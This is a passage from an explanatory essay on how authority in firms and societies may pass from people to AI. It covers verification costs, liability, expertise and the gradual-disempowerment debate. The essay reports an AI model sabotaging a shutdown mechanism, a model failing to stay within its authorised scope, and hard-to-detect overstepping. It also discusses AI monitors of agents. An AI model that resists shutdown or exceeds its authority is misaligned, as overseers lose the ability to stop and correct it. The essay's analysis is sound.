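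They expect many firms to use machines in the runaway risk zone anyway, since the firm keeps the gains and other people bear part of the risk. They also think the present arrangement, with a person checking the machine, is unstable. Like Friebel and colleagues, they worry that automating junior work will leave too few experienced people, and they add that experts are helping to train their own replacements by turning what they know into data.

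The argument has a weakness in how it defines verification. Once a machine can do a check, as it can with a software test, Catalini and colleagues count the check as execution instead. The verification that remains is expensive almost by definition, and the model can't predict how much of it there will be. Better tools could greatly reduce it. A program that checks formal proofs, for example, lets a mathematician trust a very long proof after reading little more than the statement of the theorem.

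Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both may have the same blind spots. Suppose one AI makes an error in 5 per cent of cases, and a second AI that checks its work misses a fifth of all errors. If the second misses errors at random, 1 per cent of cases still go wrong. If it learned from the same data and misses every error the first one makes, the figure stays at 5 per cent. Finding out which figure is closer to the truth would take measurements, which their theory doesn't provide.

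### Four conditions for a reversal

The models suggest that four conditions would favour a reversal: machines choose goals well, human review costs more than it adds, competition or speed penalises firms that wait for people, and owners and the law permit the change. Real authority can pass without all four. The warehouse owner's case showed that costly checking can be enough, even when the machine is mediocre.

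Choosing goals is the task machines are furthest from doing well. When a goal serves a higher one, software can try different targets and learn from the results. For example, it can judge a target of a 2 per cent chance of running out of valves by the effect on profit. Research agents did much better with a fixed score to improve than without one, and Luna, which had a whole shop to run, made no profit. A goal that serves no higher one can't be tested this way. No experiment can establish how much profit the owner ought to give up for a safer warehouse. A machine could still learn to predict her answer, and if its predictions were good enough, she might stop thinking about the question herself.

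Human review already isn't worth the reviewer's time in some narrow tasks, most clearly in chess, and fact-checking may be close to that point. The warehouse owner's condition for checking follows the same logic as the inequality for overrides, with the cost of the reviewer's time added. But employers can apply either only if they know how often the person and the machine are each right, and in hiring, bail and child protection they mostly don't. They may therefore drop useful reviewers to save on wages, because they can't see the errors those reviewers prevent.

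Giving people only the difficult cases can also cost more than it saves. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* describes a customer-service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own specialised AI model for two years and still relied on people to notice what customers weren't saying. A routine call can turn delicate halfway through, and a senior manager said that constantly switching between AI and human staff would be too expensive. This is one manager's opinion about one firm, but it shows that a machine can be better at most calls and still not be the cheapest way to handle them.

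Speed penalises waiting most obviously when an opportunity doesn't last. In Aghion and Tirole's account of urgency, a product earns money every day from its launch until a rival replaces it, and the boss must decide how long to study a proposal first. Ignoring interest, she should wait another day only if

chance of finding something better that day × (1 − α) × days left > α

If the chance is 10 per cent, waiting is worthwhile only when the product has more than 40 days left if α is 0.8, or more than 90 if α is 0.9. In share trading, an extreme case, an opportunity may last less than a second, so firms let software trade without asking anyone. People at these firms keep the right to stop the software, but that may not help much. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes before the staff got it under control.

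Competition can have the same effect where nothing is urgent. Suppose reviewing an order costs a firm £5 and prevents £8 of expected harm, of which only £3 would fall on the firm. The firm saves £2 by dropping the review, but society as a whole loses £3. A rival that keeps its reviewers has higher costs and may lose customers. Catalini and colleagues fear this process, which depends heavily on who has to pay for the harm.

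Formal authority can pass to machines only if owners agree and the law allows it. Statutes in the EU and California reserve some dismissal decisions for people, and a machine generally can't own a company or serve as its director. But real authority can pass to machines without anyone's permission.

### What keeps people in charge

People often know things that a machine doesn't, and sometimes they have good reason not to share them. A site manager may know which plumber will do her a favour and what he will expect in return. According to Silicon Continent, people keep such knowledge to themselves because sharing it would weaken their bargaining position. This knowledge matters most in disputes that no contract covers, as when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his boss's tells her less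 when she has the right to overrule him. Workers might likewise tell a machine less if it could use what they said against them.

This protection is weaker than it looks. Head office got most of the warehouse stock clerk's knowledge of valves from sales records, although she never agreed to share it. Experts may also sell what they know, since each gains from the sale even if their profession loses.

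Silicon Continent argues that organisations need somebody they can sue, dismiss or publicly blame, and that an AI agent can't fill that role. When a product launch went wrong at the loudspeaker maker Sonos, the chief executive lost his job and the company moved on. But a court can make a company pay for what its software does without finding a person who made the decision. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to specialise in insuring and guaranteeing the results of AI systems. If that happens, a business could buy cover instead of employing reviewers.

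Liability can also lead a firm to employ someone like Paul, who takes the blame but has little control. It does more good when it makes review more valuable to the firm. If the firm in the earlier example had to pay for all £8 of the harm, reviewing the order would save it £3, giving it a reason to employ someone who reviewed orders carefully.

Many people prefer a human decision-maker. US job seekers cared more about human involvement than about any other feature of a hiring procedure. Silicon Continent also reports an experiment by Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel in which the extra amount people would pay for something exclusive fell by half if a machine had made it. That result concerns goods, which are very different from decisions such as redundancies. More relevantly, the same essay describes meetings as largely rituals of fairness. Staff who lose an argument over the budget may accept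 the result because someone who must live with the consequences heard them out. Such preferences can change, however, and following them may be a disadvantage if a person takes a month to make a decision that a machine could make in a minute.

Ownership is probably the most durable obstacle to a full reversal. An owner can accept lower profits to keep control, and nobody can force her to hand over the company just because software would run it better. But ownership does little to protect workers' authority. It doesn't guarantee the owner real authority either, as shareholders found well before computers existed.

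Machines may also lose authority if they take more than their owners gave them. Catalini and colleagues cite experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and others in which o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs while working on mathematics problems. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the mechanism in 7. The researchers attribute this mainly to training that rewarded finishing the task and see no need to assume a survival instinct, though the cause makes little difference to someone trying to stop the model. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

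A company can withhold authority from a machine for this reason only if it notices the problem. If a model exceeded its authority only in ways that were hard to detect, the company might not try to stop it.

### The long-run dispute

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any machine seizing it. They claim that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them, since firms rely on workers and customers, and states rely on taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, fight the wars and produce most of the wealth, that need fades. People may still have votes and shares, but those who run companies and governments will have less reason to listen to them.

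The changes would also reinforce one another, though each step might look sensible to whoever took it. Firms that grew rich through automation could press for laws that suited them, and a government funded by taxes on those firms would depend less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and can therefore ignore their people.

A state that doesn't need its citizens' taxes will not necessarily stop serving them. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The outcome may depend on how strong a state's institutions are when the money arrives.

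Another reply is that if every citizen had a capable and loyal AI adviser, they could ask it how to avoid losing control. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. A manager whose AI warns her that she is giving up too much control may still have to carry on, because her competitors are doing the same. This argument depends on fierce competition and on nobody being able to agree on limits. Neither is certain, and laws on dismissal show that governments can impose some limits on all competitors at once.

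In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from what organisations do with it, which they expect to change over decades. Factories took roughly 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because replacing the steam engine with a motor achieved little until owners also redesigned the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, which includes specifying what it should do and monitoring the results. They don't think people need to approve every action AI takes, because audits, restricted permissions and automatic cut-outs already control many machines that are faster or stronger than their operators.

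They also expect firms to have good reasons to keep control, since an unreliable system is bad for business. This argument is most convincing when failures are quick, visible and expensive for the firm responsible. It is less convincing when the firm pays only £3 of the £8 of harm it causes, or when an investment plan's faults take ten years to appear.

Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies, partly because people start using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to adapt. This is a fair objection to a forecast of slow adoption. But the number of users is a poor measure of how much authority has moved, because a lawyer who asks a chatbot for a first draft still makes the decisions.

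The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. In a joint essay later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and several members of the group agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if developers soon built and deployed systems that could do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that AI should not currently make important decisions or run critical systems. They still disagree mainly about how soon such systems might arrive and whether institutions will have time to adapt.

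On Anthropic's internal platform, software does nearly all the monitoring of AI agents. People designed the monitors and can change them, which is the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. But if AI also came to design the monitors and judge the cases that people now review, the platform would fit Kulveit's account, and the change might not be visible from outside.

### What happens to expertise

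Much of a worker's real authority comes from knowing things the boss doesn't, so AI could also shift authority by changing the value of expertise. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two occupations that, about 40 years ago, computers seemed likely to destroy.

| | Wages | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Up 39% | Down 32% |
| Inventory clerks | Down 13% | Up 175% |

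Software took over the simpler parts of the accounting clerk's job, such as filing and basic arithmetic. The remaining work required more expertise, so fewer people could do it and it paid better. For inventory clerks, software took over tracking and pricing and left counting and carrying, which more people could do and which paid worse. Across 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018, wages rose where the remaining tasks demanded more expertise and fell where they demanded less. These findings are associations, but the warehouse's stock clerk lost her authority in much the same way.

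Autor and Thompson are confident that most adults in 2030 will still have jobs much like today's, but they are far less confident about 2040 or 2050. In one of the two futures they describe, AI creates kinds of work that nobody can yet imagine, as earlier technologies did. About 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 were in specialities that did not exist in 1940. People would keep a good deal of real authority in this future, because employers would still need knowledge that only people had. But the people with authority might not be the same ones as before, just as few displaced factory workers became programmers.

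In the other future, machines do everything better and more cheaply, and human labour loses its scarcity value. Workers now receive roughly 60 per cent of the value rich economies produce. Most people would lose that income and have nothing else to sell, and a few owners might hold most of the wealth. Autor and Thompson fear for democracy in such a society, because voters seen only as claimants may soon lose their influence. They think a rapid fall in labour's share of income could cause a crisis well before human work disappeared.

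This is close to Kulveit's worry, except that here a few people may remain firmly in charge. Most of the population would have lost its say even if the machines were perfectly obedient.

To guard against this, Autor and Thompson propose giving everyone a meaningful ownership share in productive assets from birth. Unlike a basic income, this would not need continual political support for redistribution. It would also give people formal authority if the shares carried votes. But millions of small owners would find it even harder to control a company than today's shareholders do, especially if they lacked the means to check its decisions.
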